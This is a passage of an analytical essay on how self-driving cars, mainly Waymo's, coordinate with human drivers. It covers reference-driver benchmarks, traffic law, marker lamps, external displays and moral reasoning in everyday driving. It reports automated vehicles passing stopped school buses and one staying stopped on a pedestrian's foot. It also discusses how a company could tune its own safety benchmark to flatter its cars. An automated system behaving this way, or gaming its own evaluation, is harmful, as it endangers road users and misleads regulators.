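The researchers tuned the model by hand to fit two kinds of conflict. For a car braking ahead, they used a published analysis of how quickly people brake, along with records of how hard people braked on real roads in the United States and Africa. For an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, they used a simulator study from Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers in each of three versions.

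They then tried the model, without retuning it, on a simulator study from Guelph, Canada, in which a car turned right on a red light into the path of a driver who had priority. The study had two versions, with 26 people's first responses in each. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'. Like the drivers, it avoided most collisions in the easier version and often crashed in the harder one.

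More impressively, the model also failed where most people did. In one version of the Leeds study, the oncoming car headed straight for the driver. Most people hit it, and the model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, that fell to 52 per cent, so its limited ability to plan under pressure explains some of the crashes. Uncertainty about where the other car was going, and a lingering expectation that it would return to its lane, help explain the rest.

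The model matched human drivers less closely elsewhere. In the Leeds scenarios, it did not reproduce how the timing of people's steering changed between versions. Its reaction times also varied less than people's. In the harder Canadian version, about a tenth of the drivers crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because of distraction, which the model does not include.

### A yardstick made by the company it measures

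A model can predict people's behaviour well and still be a poor standard for what they ought to do. The drivers in the simulators were ordinary participants, and calling a model of them "careful and competent" adds a judgement that cannot come from data. In the hardest Leeds version, a self-driving car that crashed 70 per cent of the time would beat the benchmark. Other drivers might reasonably expect more from a machine that is never distracted by a phone.

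Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, and Waymo uses the result to assess its own cars. Thirteen parameters could be tuned, and the results are most sensitive to λ. A smaller λ produces a slower driver, which would make any car look better by comparison.

Nothing suggests that Waymo did this, and the Canadian results are evidence against it, since the researchers hadn't tuned the model to them. But the company can also choose which conflicts to simulate when it tests its cars. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can look for weaknesses, and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies. Having a regulator set the parameters and choose the test cases would be a stronger safeguard. The UN lane-keeping regulation already includes a cruder public model, in which a competent and careful driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in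 as a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.

ReD is a very limited guide to driving customs. It includes only the few norms that the researchers wrote in for each scenario, and it can't negotiate at a narrowing or a four-way stop because the other cars don't react to it. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn that the model may not transfer beyond the English-speaking countries where most of its assumptions come from. Waymo expects to extend it to interactions between road users. The tests published so far begin when somebody else creates a conflict, so they would not catch a car that stops for no reason and confuses the driver behind.

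### The careful and competent driver in British law

British courts have used a similar standard for decades. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if her driving falls below what "would be expected of a competent and careful driver", and dangerously if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a tougher standard than the average driver.

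The Act is only partly in force. In June 2025 the government announced that small pilot passenger services could begin in spring 2026, and that it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Until the principles and the approval process are in place, the phrase sets an aim, but engineers can't use it to determine when a car has met that aim.

Existing law doesn't help much in deciding what other drivers may expect of a self-driving car. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a careful and competent driver presumably follows the rules and takes reasonable care, with little guidance beyond that. The police seldom see or prosecute human drivers' minor breaches, but a self-driving car records every time it goes 1 mph over the limit. Prosecuting each breach would hold the car to a standard that human drivers don't meet, while overlooking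 them would require someone to decide which breaches don't matter.

Reed and colleagues want governments, with advice from citizens, to define "ethical goal functions" that score the likely results of an action. A car could then mount the pavement or exceed a speed limit when that lowered the overall risk. Different regions could weigh the results differently. This is more flexible than a list of rules, but other drivers would find it harder to predict what a car would do.

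British law goes a little beyond safety, because a driver also commits an offence if she drives without reasonable consideration for others and inconveniences them. Reed and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might fall short of this standard if it behaved in ways other road users could not predict. A car that hesitated at a roundabout could then be at fault even if nobody hit it. This standard comes closest of these legal standards to covering customs, though a court would still have to decide what people were entitled to predict.

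### The duty of care as a social contract

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford who worked on the question with Ford, thinks the law already contains the agreement drivers have with each other. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says he and his collaborators found it in traffic codes, appeal court decisions and jury instructions. Drivers owe each other a duty of care, and they fulfil it by obeying traffic law except when they have to break it to avoid a collision.

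If a cyclist swerves in front of a self-driving car, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid him if there is no oncoming traffic, but it may not swerve into an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong. If another driver runs a red light, he has broken his duty to the car, but the car still owes him a duty of care and must do everything it physically can to avoid him without involving anyone else.

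A big practical advantage of Gerdes's principle is that people who follow the rules would know what to expect from every company's cars, before and after every update. The principle also covers people who break the rules, whom a strict reading of right of way would leave unprotected.

But drivers rely on much that isn't in the law, and Gerdes wants to leave some of it out of the standard. He rejects the view that a self-driving car should speed because people do. That seems right, since speeding makes crashes worse. His principle is less convincing for the delivery truck that Waymo's Chris Ludwick described, since driving round it prevents a delay and not a collision. Unless the local code has an exception for obstructions, as many do, a car that followed the principle would wait behind the truck until it left. The same car would brake for someone making a Pittsburgh left but never make one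 itself. Where the law doesn't cover merging, the car couldn't use the principle to decide whether to let in one driver or three.

Gerdes says that when engineers break the duty of care down into requirements, they get a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a reasonable speed, and the result starts to look a bit like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). So even an approach that begins with a social contract gives the software mostly safety margins.

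### Tickets for driverless cars

For years, police in California could do little when a car with nobody in it broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to give the company a "notice of noncompliance", according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Companies must send the DMV details of incidents within 72 hours, or 24 for serious cases. Repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly tough penalties, up to the loss of the company's permit. The rules also require companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and move their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave.

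A notice to Waymo could lead to a software fix for more than 4,000 cars, whereas a ticket might improve one human driver's habits. The DMV can also act without waiting for notices to accumulate, as it did when it barred Waymo from the freeways.

An officer can only give a notice for breaking a law, though. A car that keeps starting and stopping at a four-way stop may annoy everyone there without breaking any law, while the owner might get a notice if the car rolls around a delivery truck to let the traffic behind it through. If companies respond by making their cars follow the law strictly, the notices could bring back some of the stiff driving that originally surprised people.

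### Testing for common sense

The driving test in Britain lasts about 40 minutes, and the authorities assume that a learner who passes has enough common sense for all the situations that didn't come up. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, argue that self-driving cars probably shouldn't get the same benefit of the doubt. They want tests of ordinary driving to replace debates about whom a car should hit. According to the trade site Inside Autonomous Vehicles, their six criteria are that a car's behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

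"Reasonable" covers cases that a safety margin can't. The car that has already waited for four others at the narrowing still complies with RSS if it waits for the fifth and the sixth. There is no conflict for a reference driver to respond to and no offence for the police to report. But British examiners already mark learners down for undue hesitation, and they could do the same to the car.

The criteria can conflict. If "uniform" means that a car should merge in the same way everywhere, it will either break the law in Germany or merge in a way that drivers in Minnesota see as cheating. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that developers can fit their software to the scenarios in a test. An examiner could add an unexpected scenario, but two sensible examiners might disagree about whether the car responded well.

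No road authority appears to have made the six criteria a condition of putting a self-driving car on the road. Britain has an opportunity to use them, because its ministers have to define what a careful and competent driver means for software. Their definition could cover hesitation and consideration for others as well as collisions, but the Act requires them only to aim for a level of safety.

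## Labels, signals and changes on the human side

Standards and better software change how a self-driving car drives. Some other remedies instead change what Ben knows about the car, or how he drives. Chater and colleagues describe four ways of arranging traffic, which differ greatly in what they require of human drivers.

| Arrangement | What it asks of other drivers | What is still unknown | Nearest parallel |
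|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cars that negotiate like people | Nothing new | Whether software can do this safely and acceptably | A program that passes for a person in conversation |
| Cars that show when they are driving themselves | Noticing the sign and switching expectations | How easily people can adjust | Autopilot in aircraft |
| Distinctive pods with simple, predictable behaviour | Treating the pod as a machine | Whether people will try to negotiate with it anyway | Any machine that people learn to use |
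| Separate roads | Giving up some space | Whether anyone can build a parallel network | Driverless metro trains |

Today's robotaxis don't fit neatly into any row. Waymo wants its cars to negotiate like people, but their sensors and empty driver's seats make them easy to tell from ordinary cars. Zoox's robotaxi looks like a pod, with no steering wheel and passengers who face each other, but it has to merge and take turns like any other car. A truly simple pod would be easy to predict, like a tram. But other drivers keep out of a tram's way because it is heavy and can't swerve. If a pod stopped for everyone, they could hold it up all day.

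Separate roads avoid the problem. In 2011, Heathrow Airport opened a dedicated track for small driverless pods between a terminal and a car park. That works for a single busy route, but it would not help Anna on a residential street.

### Turquoise lamps

A sign that a car is driving itself matters most at Level 3, because the car looks the same whether the software or the person is in control. In 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada would allow turquoise marker lights on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. California's permit covered test cars on freeways, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. According to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz receives approvals for turquoise-coloured automated driving marker lights*, the company chose turquoise because it is easy to see and hard to confuse with traffic lights or emergency vehicles. The lights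 would also let police officers check whether the person at the wheel is allowed to do something other than drive.

Germany has since given Mercedes permission to test the lights nationwide until July 2028, according to Interia's *Rewolucja w oświetleniu aut. Nowy kolor oficjalnie dopuszczony przepisami*. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed an American standard. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, a car could carry four to eight cyan lamps, which would shine steadily while the software was driving and nobody was expected to watch the road. They would all go off as soon as a person had to start watching again. The standard is still only a proposal, and the public had until late November to comment.

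Mercedes may have little use for the lamps for now. UA.News' *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for autonomous vehicles* reports that it abandoned the idea in favour of a "Level 2++" system. Such a system still needs a person to watch the road, so its lamps would have to stay off under NHTSA's proposal. But some Chinese carmakers have fitted similar lamps that come on with Level 2 assistance. A driver used to those would learn that turquoise means somebody is supervising, the opposite of what NHTSA intends.

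No company would have to fit the lamps either. If a tenth of the cars on a road were driving themselves and half of those had lamps, about one in nineteen of the cars without a lit lamp would be self-driving. Ben would usually be right to assume that a car without a lit lamp had a human driver.

### Whether marking the cars helps

Most people want to be able to tell when a car is driving itself. NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify self-driving cars, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The social scientist Jack Stilgoe reported in 2022 that 87 per cent of nearly 5,000 people surveyed in Britain thought it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44 per cent of a smaller group of experts.

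The case for marking self-driving cars is that other drivers need to know whether to expect human or automated behaviour. If Ben is behind a car waiting to turn right, a lamp on the back could remind him that it may wait for a larger gap than he would. But he has to notice the lamp and know how such cars behave. SlashGear's *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* reports that Mercedes accepts part of this, and considers the lamps useful provided the public learns what they mean. Learning what the colour means is easier than learning how a particular car will behave, because the lamp doesn't show which company's software is driving or whether a recent update made the car more assertive.

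Drivers in San Francisco have been able to recognise Waymos for years, which makes the city a rough test of whether recognition helps. People there still rear-end Waymos about as often as they rear-end each other, according to the estimate from Waymo's injury figures. Recognition alone evidently doesn't prevent these crashes, although there might have been more of them if the cars had looked ordinary.

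The argument against labels is that they make self-driving cars easier to bully. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment on NHTSA's proposal from Maxim Vovenko, who expects some drivers to cut in front of marked cars or brake-check them because they count on the software to avoid a collision. Volvo had the same worry in 2016, when it planned to leave its self-driving test cars in Britain unmarked. One of its engineers was fairly sure that people would brake hard in front of marked cars. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives this some support. In its small Dutch field test, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car they believed was automated.

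The costs at the narrowing show when a lamp would make the difference. Suppose one car in ten is self-driving and waits 99.5 per cent of the time, while human drivers wait half the time. If Ben can't tell them apart, the oncoming car has about a 55 per cent chance of waiting. He can expect to lose 450 by going and about 7 by waiting, so he waits. If a lamp identifies the self-driving car, he can expect to lose

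1000 × 0.005 = 5 if he goes, and

4 + 6 × 0.995 ≈ 10 if he waits.

So the human driver goes first. But the lamp encourages drivers to take advantage of the car only if the car is almost certain to give way, which depends on how the company programs it.

Leaving self-driving cars unmarked is also a poor defence against drivers who want to take advantage of them, and it would deprive other drivers of a useful warning. Drivers soon recognise a car that always stops fully and never edges forward, and those most interested in exploiting it will probably learn first.

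A signal can be useful without identifying the vehicle as self-driving. American truck drivers who stop on the shoulder have to set out warning triangles, which a truck with no one in it can't do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 regulators let driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Todd Spencer, president of a truckers' association, objects that this relaxes safety standards for an industry that resists transparency. But the beacon is easy for other drivers to understand, because they already know to keep clear of a stopped truck with flashing lights. A similar warning might have helped the Honda driver who came down the ramp onto US 101.

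### Displays that announce a decision

A lamp that shows who is driving doesn't help Ben decide whether to go. Designers have therefore proposed external displays, such as a front panel that shows whether the car is yielding or going.

Most experiments on these displays have used pedestrians. One of the best with drivers, *After you?!* (2020), uses Anna and Ben's situation. Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler had 43 people in a driving simulator meet an automated car where the road narrowed. The drivers got through faster and crashed less often when the car had a display showing what it would do. This is good evidence that drivers can use such a display, but without it the car gave them few other cues.

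In a later study, *Communication via motion* (2021), Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler tested movement on its own. They found that a car could communicate effectively by shifting towards the edge of the road to yield or towards the middle to claim the gap. This kind of movement needs no panel, and Ben already knows how to interpret it.

The main criticism of displays is that a vehicle's movement already shows what it will do. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between vehicles and pedestrians at six places in three European countries. Drivers and pedestrians hardly ever used horns, headlights or hand gestures. Pedestrians questioned afterwards said they had decided when to cross based on how the vehicle behaved. Two drivers meeting where the road narrows may signal to each other more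 often, since both are moving and neither has a kerb to wait on.

Bayes' rule shows how much a display could add. If the car slows gently, Ben's estimate that it will yield is 56 per cent. Suppose a panel reading "yielding" lights up 95 per cent of the time when the car is going to yield and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. His estimate becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 96 per cent.

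If the car slows early and firmly, the panel raises his estimate only from 86 to 99 per cent. Displays therefore help most when the car's movement is ambiguous, and engineers can often remove the ambiguity by changing how the car moves.

This calculation favours the display because it treats the panel and the car's movement as independent evidence. The same software controls both, so if it fails to detect Ben, both can be wrong at once. A panel also can't guarantee that the car will keep yielding. The family who stepped off the kerb after a self-driving car had waited for 11 seconds would have been worse off if the car had displayed a "yielding" sign. Ben also can't always tell whom the message is for. "Yielding" may be meant for a pedestrian he can't see, in which case he should stay where he is.

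Displays are more promising where other drivers can't tell from a car's movement why it is acting as it is. In 2024 Waymo began using the panels on its cars' roofs to show drivers behind that a pedestrian was crossing in front, which explains a stop that might otherwise look pointless. The Understanding AI review, which covers a later period, still includes six rear-end crashes that happened while a Waymo was giving way to someone. The symbol therefore doesn't always work, but those six crashes don't show how many others it prevented.

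Signals could also run from human drivers to self-driving cars. Ben's own car could monitor him, predict what he is about to do and send the prediction to the self-driving car he is facing. If it detected his foot moving towards the brake, the other car would receive the warning slightly before he slowed down. But the signal would be a forecast of Ben's behaviour rather than a message from him. Older cars couldn't send it, and plenty of drivers would hate their car sharing predictions about them.

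### Making people drive more like machines

Much of the debate about mixed traffic is about whether self-driving cars should copy human habits, including bad ones such as speeding. A few philosophers have suggested that people could instead adapt to the software's habits where these are lawful and safer, with the help of speed limiters, alcohol locks and collision warnings.

An example with speed shows why this could help. Suppose Ben is driving at 36 mph, 1.5 seconds behind a self-driving car that is keeping to the 30 mph limit. The car brakes hard, and Ben reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes just as firmly. At 30 mph he would have stopped in time, but at 36 mph he needs about 6.6 metres more and hits the car at roughly 20 mph. The extra 6 mph has about the same effect as reacting half a second later at 30 mph.

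If the driver behind was looking at his phone, a collision warning could give him back some of that half-second. IIHS research published in 2017 found that cars with a warning alone ran into the back of other vehicles 27 per cent less often, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50 per cent less often. Waymo's cars have improved least on rear-end crashes, so equipment on the car behind may prevent more of them than any change to the Waymo. Alcohol locks would also make drivers more consistently alert.

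None of these devices makes it clear whose turn it is. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit may be just as confused by a robotaxi that hesitates at a four-way stop. The devices reduce the harm when expectations fail, but do much less to align them.

### Freedom and dignity

Speed limiters annoy people in a way that marker lamps don't. A Canadian truck driver went to court over his, arguing that it violated his fundamental freedoms. Those who favour limiters reply that a person is legally free to do what the law permits and morally free to do what morality permits, and neither permits driving that greatly increases the danger to others. A limiter takes away only the physical ability to do something the driver had no right to do.

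That works against someone who simply wants to speed, but less well if he needs to accelerate out of danger, which can be justified even above the limit. In the truck driver's case in 2015, Ontario's Court of Appeal accepted that a limiter could sometimes put a driver at risk, but upheld the law because of its overall benefit to safety.

A subtler objection concerns dignity. The legal theorists Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, and later Jeremy Waldron, connected human dignity with people's ability to apply the law to themselves. A driver who sees a 30 sign and slows down is exercising that ability, but a car that won't go any faster takes away the chance to do so.

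Defenders of limiters accept the ideal but deny that it has to govern every activity regardless of the consequences. They argue that safety and mutual concern matter more on the road, that drivers would still have many other rules to apply for themselves, and that protection from serious injury is also part of a dignified life. Their argument seems convincing for speed, where the limit is a number and obeying it takes little judgement. It would be much less convincing for a device that decided when Ben had to let someone merge, because letting people in is one way drivers show each other consideration.

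As a compromise, the European Union has required every new car sold there since July 2024 to have a system that detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or makes the accelerator pedal push back. The driver can override it or switch it off. This addresses the worries about emergencies and dignity but reduces the safety benefit, because the drivers who most want to speed can switch it off too.

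### Whether a safer car creates a duty

One bold argument for changing how people drive is that self-driving cars alter what drivers owe each other. If automated driving proves significantly safer, people who keep driving are choosing the more dangerous option. On this view, they should either switch or take extra precautions, such as accepting a speed limiter.

Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the company's 271.3 million miles, or 3.8 per million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at that rate would be in an injury crash about once every 22 years. If the full 82 per cent reduction applied to her, switching to Waymo would prevent one injury crash about every 27 years.

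That is a large benefit, but not all of it counts towards a duty to others. Sometimes the person hurt would be the driver herself, and other drivers would have caused many of the crashes. The comparison is also with the average driver, so a sober, attentive driver would reduce the danger by less.

Most people also can't switch to a self-driving car, because nobody sells a Level 4 car to private buyers and robotaxis run only in certain cities. The California DMV has banned Waymo from the state's freeways, which removes the supposedly safer option there. Land Line reports that 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles reported in the state by 19 November involved Waymos. Waymo drives most of the driverless miles, so that count doesn't show that its cars are dangerous, but the ban does show that a car can be safer on city streets without being safer everywhere.

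Trains have been far safer than cars for decades, yet few people think that someone who drives to a city with good rail service is wronging anyone. If a safer alternative were enough to create a duty to use it, that driver would have had one all along. A defender of the duty could answer that a robotaxi might take the driver door to door, while a train doesn't. But then the duty depends on cost and convenience as well as safety, and it will apply to different people at different times.

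The argument is stronger for precautions. A collision warning costs little, and a driver can accept one without giving up driving. It also prevents about a quarter of the crashes in which a driver runs into the car ahead, so it would be worth having even if robotaxis had never existed. Robotaxis add a comparison. Once people see a car get through rush hour without speeding or texting, those habits are harder to excuse as an unavoidable part of driving.

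### Keeping a person involved

A company could have the car's occupant handle awkward situations instead of teaching the software to behave like a person. The car would drive itself on the open road, and the occupant would take over where the road narrows.

Whether that is fair depends on whether ordinary people can do what the car requires of them. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2014 that requiring people to take over just before a crash would be unfair, because they can't be expected to react in time. But someone could reasonably take the wheel for a construction zone if the car warned her a mile ahead.

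Negotiating with another driver is closer to the emergency. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, but Anna and Ben's whole encounter lasted about five. Chater and colleagues add that such encounters are common and unpredictable in towns, and that a person busy with something else won't be able to turn their attention to the encounter and work out what to do.

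They also doubt that software without human-level negotiating skills could reliably tell which encounters to hand over. They compare this to chess, where it is hard to tell that a position is difficult without trying to find a move. A car might see an empty gap and a slowing lorry at the narrowing and classify the situation as easy, when any experienced driver would know the lorry was about to come through.

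A person who watched the road the whole time could catch cases like that, but she would then be supervising a Level 2 car and would have to stay alert through long stretches with nothing to correct. Remote workers can watch instead, but during San Francisco's power cut their answers came too late for a queue of cars at a dark junction. Human help is most useful when the car can detect the problem early and has somewhere safe to wait.

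## Whether the car needs human moral judgement

A remote worker can't always answer in time, so the software sometimes has to act alone in a situation nobody planned for. People disagree about what it needs in order to do that well. On the thin reading of a shared moral sense, it is enough for the car and human drivers to predict each other accurately. The car's conduct also has to reflect what road users owe each other on the thick reading.

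### Trains, lifts and readable conduct

Everyday experience supports the view that a self-driving car needs only to behave predictably, because people already coordinate safely with machines that have no morals. People waiting on a station platform don't think about whether the train is considerate, and they use lifts knowing only that the doors will close after a few seconds and reopen if an arm is in the way. If predictable behaviour is enough in these cases, it might be enough for a car.

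But trains and lifts have very little to decide. A train can't leave its rails, and a lift doesn't choose who gets in first. The people waiting settle that themselves, and someone will usually hold the door for a man on crutches. They can easily make all the moral judgements because the machine does only a few things. At the narrowing, the car is one of the two parties, so nobody else can make its half of the judgement.

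Readable conduct can also be wrong. The Waymo that stayed stopped on a teenager's foot in Scottsdale for more than eight minutes was very easy to read, and so is a driver who indicates and then forces his way to the front of a merge.

A defender of the thin reading can partly answer this by saying that the software could treat people's moral reactions as one more thing to predict. If it learned that drivers resent a fifth car that follows four others through a gap, it could take its turn after the fourth without any notion of fairness, much as a tourist can learn when to tip without believing in tipping. Such predictions would also help in some situations that no rule covers, because people often react to new cases the way they reacted to old ones.

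A car designed to avoid annoying people will favour whoever complains most. A driver who expects everyone to make way for him may be a bully, and people whom drivers have ignored for years may have stopped objecting. The car would need a standard for deciding which expectations deserve respect, and it can't get one from predicting how people will react.

### Moral choices at a crosswalk

In *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich describes working with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. He had expected to discuss whose life a car should save in a crash, and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how it should approach a crosswalk.

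He came to think the crosswalk was the harder problem. A car going faster than walking pace can't always stop for a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody would accept traffic at walking pace. Any faster speed trades pedestrians' safety against other people's time.

For example, a self-driving car that needs 22 metres to stop from 30 mph needs only about 11 from 20 mph. Driving the last 100 metres before a crosswalk at 20 mph instead of 30 takes just under 4 seconds longer. The choice hardly matters for a single driver, but if each of Waymo's 500,000 or so weekly rides passed ten crosswalks, the slower approach would add about 5,000 hours to passengers' journeys every week. It would also halve the distance the car needs to stop for a child.

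Himmelreich writes that "algorithms become policy" in a future where every car drives itself. But a company with thousands of self-driving cars is already making policy when it chooses how fast they drive.

Copying human drivers wouldn't avoid the choice, and he thinks it would make the results less fair. He cites research in Portland, where twice as many cars passed black pedestrians at crosswalks as passed white pedestrians before someone yielded, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A program that learned this habit would be predictable to the drivers around it. This is the best argument against the thin reading, which gives no grounds for calling the habit a fault.

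Himmelreich shows that ordinary driving involves moral choices, but the car doesn't necessarily have to make them. Whoever sets the timing of a traffic light also divides delay between drivers and pedestrians, and nobody thinks the light needs moral judgement. Engineers and officials can choose a car's approach speed in the same way. The comparison is less helpful when a builder waves the car round a burst water main, because nobody chose a setting for that situation in advance.

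### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 12 academics and 6 people from industry about this kind of everyday choice. The experts' fields ranged from motion planning to ethics and law. They first explained what a self-driving car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom.

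The experts then watched a video of a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in view.

A later part of the questionnaire describes what three people want and three things the car could do. The researchers left the answers to this part for future work.

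| What the car does | Passenger: arrive on time | Cyclist: a safe distance | Policymaker: everyone in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays behind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Squeezes past in its own lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Crosses the lines to pass | Yes | Yes | No |

When asked what would happen next, some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist, mainly because of the law and safety. Others predicted that it would overtake, often because the passenger would lose patience and take the wheel. One expert thought overtaking would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was doing less than 10 mph. The cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, so this exception would apply only if the car had been doing less than 20 mph.

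Some experts also volunteered what the car ought to do. Only one, the specialist in law, said that it should stay behind the cyclist. At least six thought it should overtake. They worried about the traffic building up behind, the passenger's frustration and the stress for a cyclist with a car close behind him. The experts disagreed about safety, as one saw overtaking as the risky manoeuvre and another thought that following would disrupt traffic and create risk.

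Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as it stays fully safe. The car should still obey the law by default, and may depart from it only within limits and for a good reason.

"Fully safe" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the car is doing 30 mph and the cyclist 15. If the car has to gain 25 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and pull in again, it spends nearly 4 seconds on the wrong side of the road and covers 50 metres. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers another 50, so the self-driving car needs to see at least 100 metres of empty road, plus any safety margin. Someone has to decide how large that margin should be, and one of the experts pointed out that insisting on zero risk could mean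 never moving at all.

The guidelines also rest on a narrow group of experts. The paper lists 17 of the 18 under the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. It is also inconsistent about one expert, whom it counts among those who wanted the car to overtake but later describes as favouring strict rule-following on principle. The study is useful for identifying the competing reasons, but much less useful for deciding which should take priority.

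### Responding to the reasons of the people affected

The study builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics feared that such a weapon could kill the wrong people and leave nobody responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions. "Tracking" requires a machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine understands it and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

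A car can track a cyclist's reasons without a human at the wheel. Two self-driving cars might stay behind a cyclist, one because he needs room and the other only because its program forbids crossing the line. They behave identically until he stops at the edge of the lane and waves them past. The first car was tracking his need for room and now has no reason to wait, so it checks the road and goes. The second stays behind him because its program still forbids crossing the line.

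Tracking seems to describe what a car needs better than either readable conduct or a conscience does. The car doesn't have to care about the cyclist, but it has to respond to the facts a considerate driver would respond to, and stop responding when those facts change. Waymo's software failed at this kind of tracking around school buses, because it misread what the bus driver wanted.

The theory is less helpful when reasons conflict. In every row of the table somebody is disappointed, and tracking doesn't determine who that should be. Deciding which reasons are "relevant" also takes moral judgement. Presumably the passenger's meeting is a relevant reason and a driver's prejudice against some pedestrians is not, but somebody has to draw that distinction before engineers can build it into a car.

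### Reasons that other people can follow

The philosopher Regina Rini, in *Raising good robots*, worries about the opposite case, in which a machine has excellent moral judgement and people still refuse to live with it. She compares it to a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some experts took for a mistake. They could tell that AlphaGo had played well because it won, but morality has no final score. If robots began protecting sofas as carefully as babies, people couldn't tell whether the robots had seen something humans had missed or had gone badly wrong, and would almost certainly shut them down. Rini concludes that people won't let machines become morally much better than humans because they won't let machines become too different from humans.

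She thinks machines need not agree with us, but that they owe us an intelligible reason for what they do, as teenagers owe their parents. By this she means a reason that others can imagine someone finding morally compelling, even if they reject it themselves. She thinks people should argue with a machine that can give such reasons, and stop it only when it threatens obvious, immediate harm.

Rini writes about future machines that can reflect on their own choices. A robotaxi can't, so Waymo doesn't wrong it by changing its software. Her exception for immediate harm would also cover much of driving, since an odd choice at 30 mph can easily hurt someone. But her idea of an intelligible reason is useful without the rest of her argument, because it sets a stricter standard than predictability without requiring people to agree.

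A car has no time to explain its actions during an encounter. Anna and Ben's lasted five seconds, and a panel on the roof can show little more than a symbol. People therefore need to know beforehand what the car will do, from a published rule or from long experience of cars that behave consistently. Explanations can come afterwards, when a cyclist complains or a regulator investigates.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars had driven past school buses with extended stop arms because they were wrongly trying to make way for the buses. The explanation doesn't excuse what the cars did, but people can follow it, and it pointed to a repair. If Waymo had instead replied that moving off had received the highest score, that might have been equally true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone understand or fix the problem.

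It is also easy to make up an explanation after the event. Human drivers do so too, but a court can question them, whereas a company can choose which parts of a complicated program to describe. An explanation is more trustworthy if the car recorded the factors used in its decision at the time.

### Traffic laws as costs

A planner with explicit priorities can keep that kind of record. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that chooses the path with the lowest total cost. In a simple version, the cost is

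*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ Σ |*δ*(*i* + 1) − *δ*(*i*)|,

where *e*(*i*) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment *i* and *δ*(*i*) is its steering angle. A larger *C*₁ keeps the car closer to the path, and a larger *C*₂ makes the steering gentler.

Engineers can also add constraints, which the planner may trade off only when it cannot satisfy them all. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, and constraints to moral rules that hold regardless of results. They would make avoiding collisions a constraint, giving priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects.

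One proposal is to treat traffic laws as costs, because human drivers do, for example when they cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the lane. If the lane boundaries are absolute constraints, the car stops and blocks the traffic behind it. If crossing them only has a cost, the car can go round when the other lane is clear. The cost should stay high where the car can't see far enough.

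The car's choice then depends on the weights. Suppose crossing the line carries a penalty of 30 and each second of delay a penalty of 1. The car will wait behind a cyclist who would hold it up for 10 seconds but pass one who would hold it up for two minutes. Now suppose that driving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone also carries a penalty of 30. Over ten miles, speeding saves 171 seconds, so the car will speed. The formula treats the two offences alike, and whoever sets the weights has to supply any moral difference between them.

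### Whether cars should copy common rule-breaking

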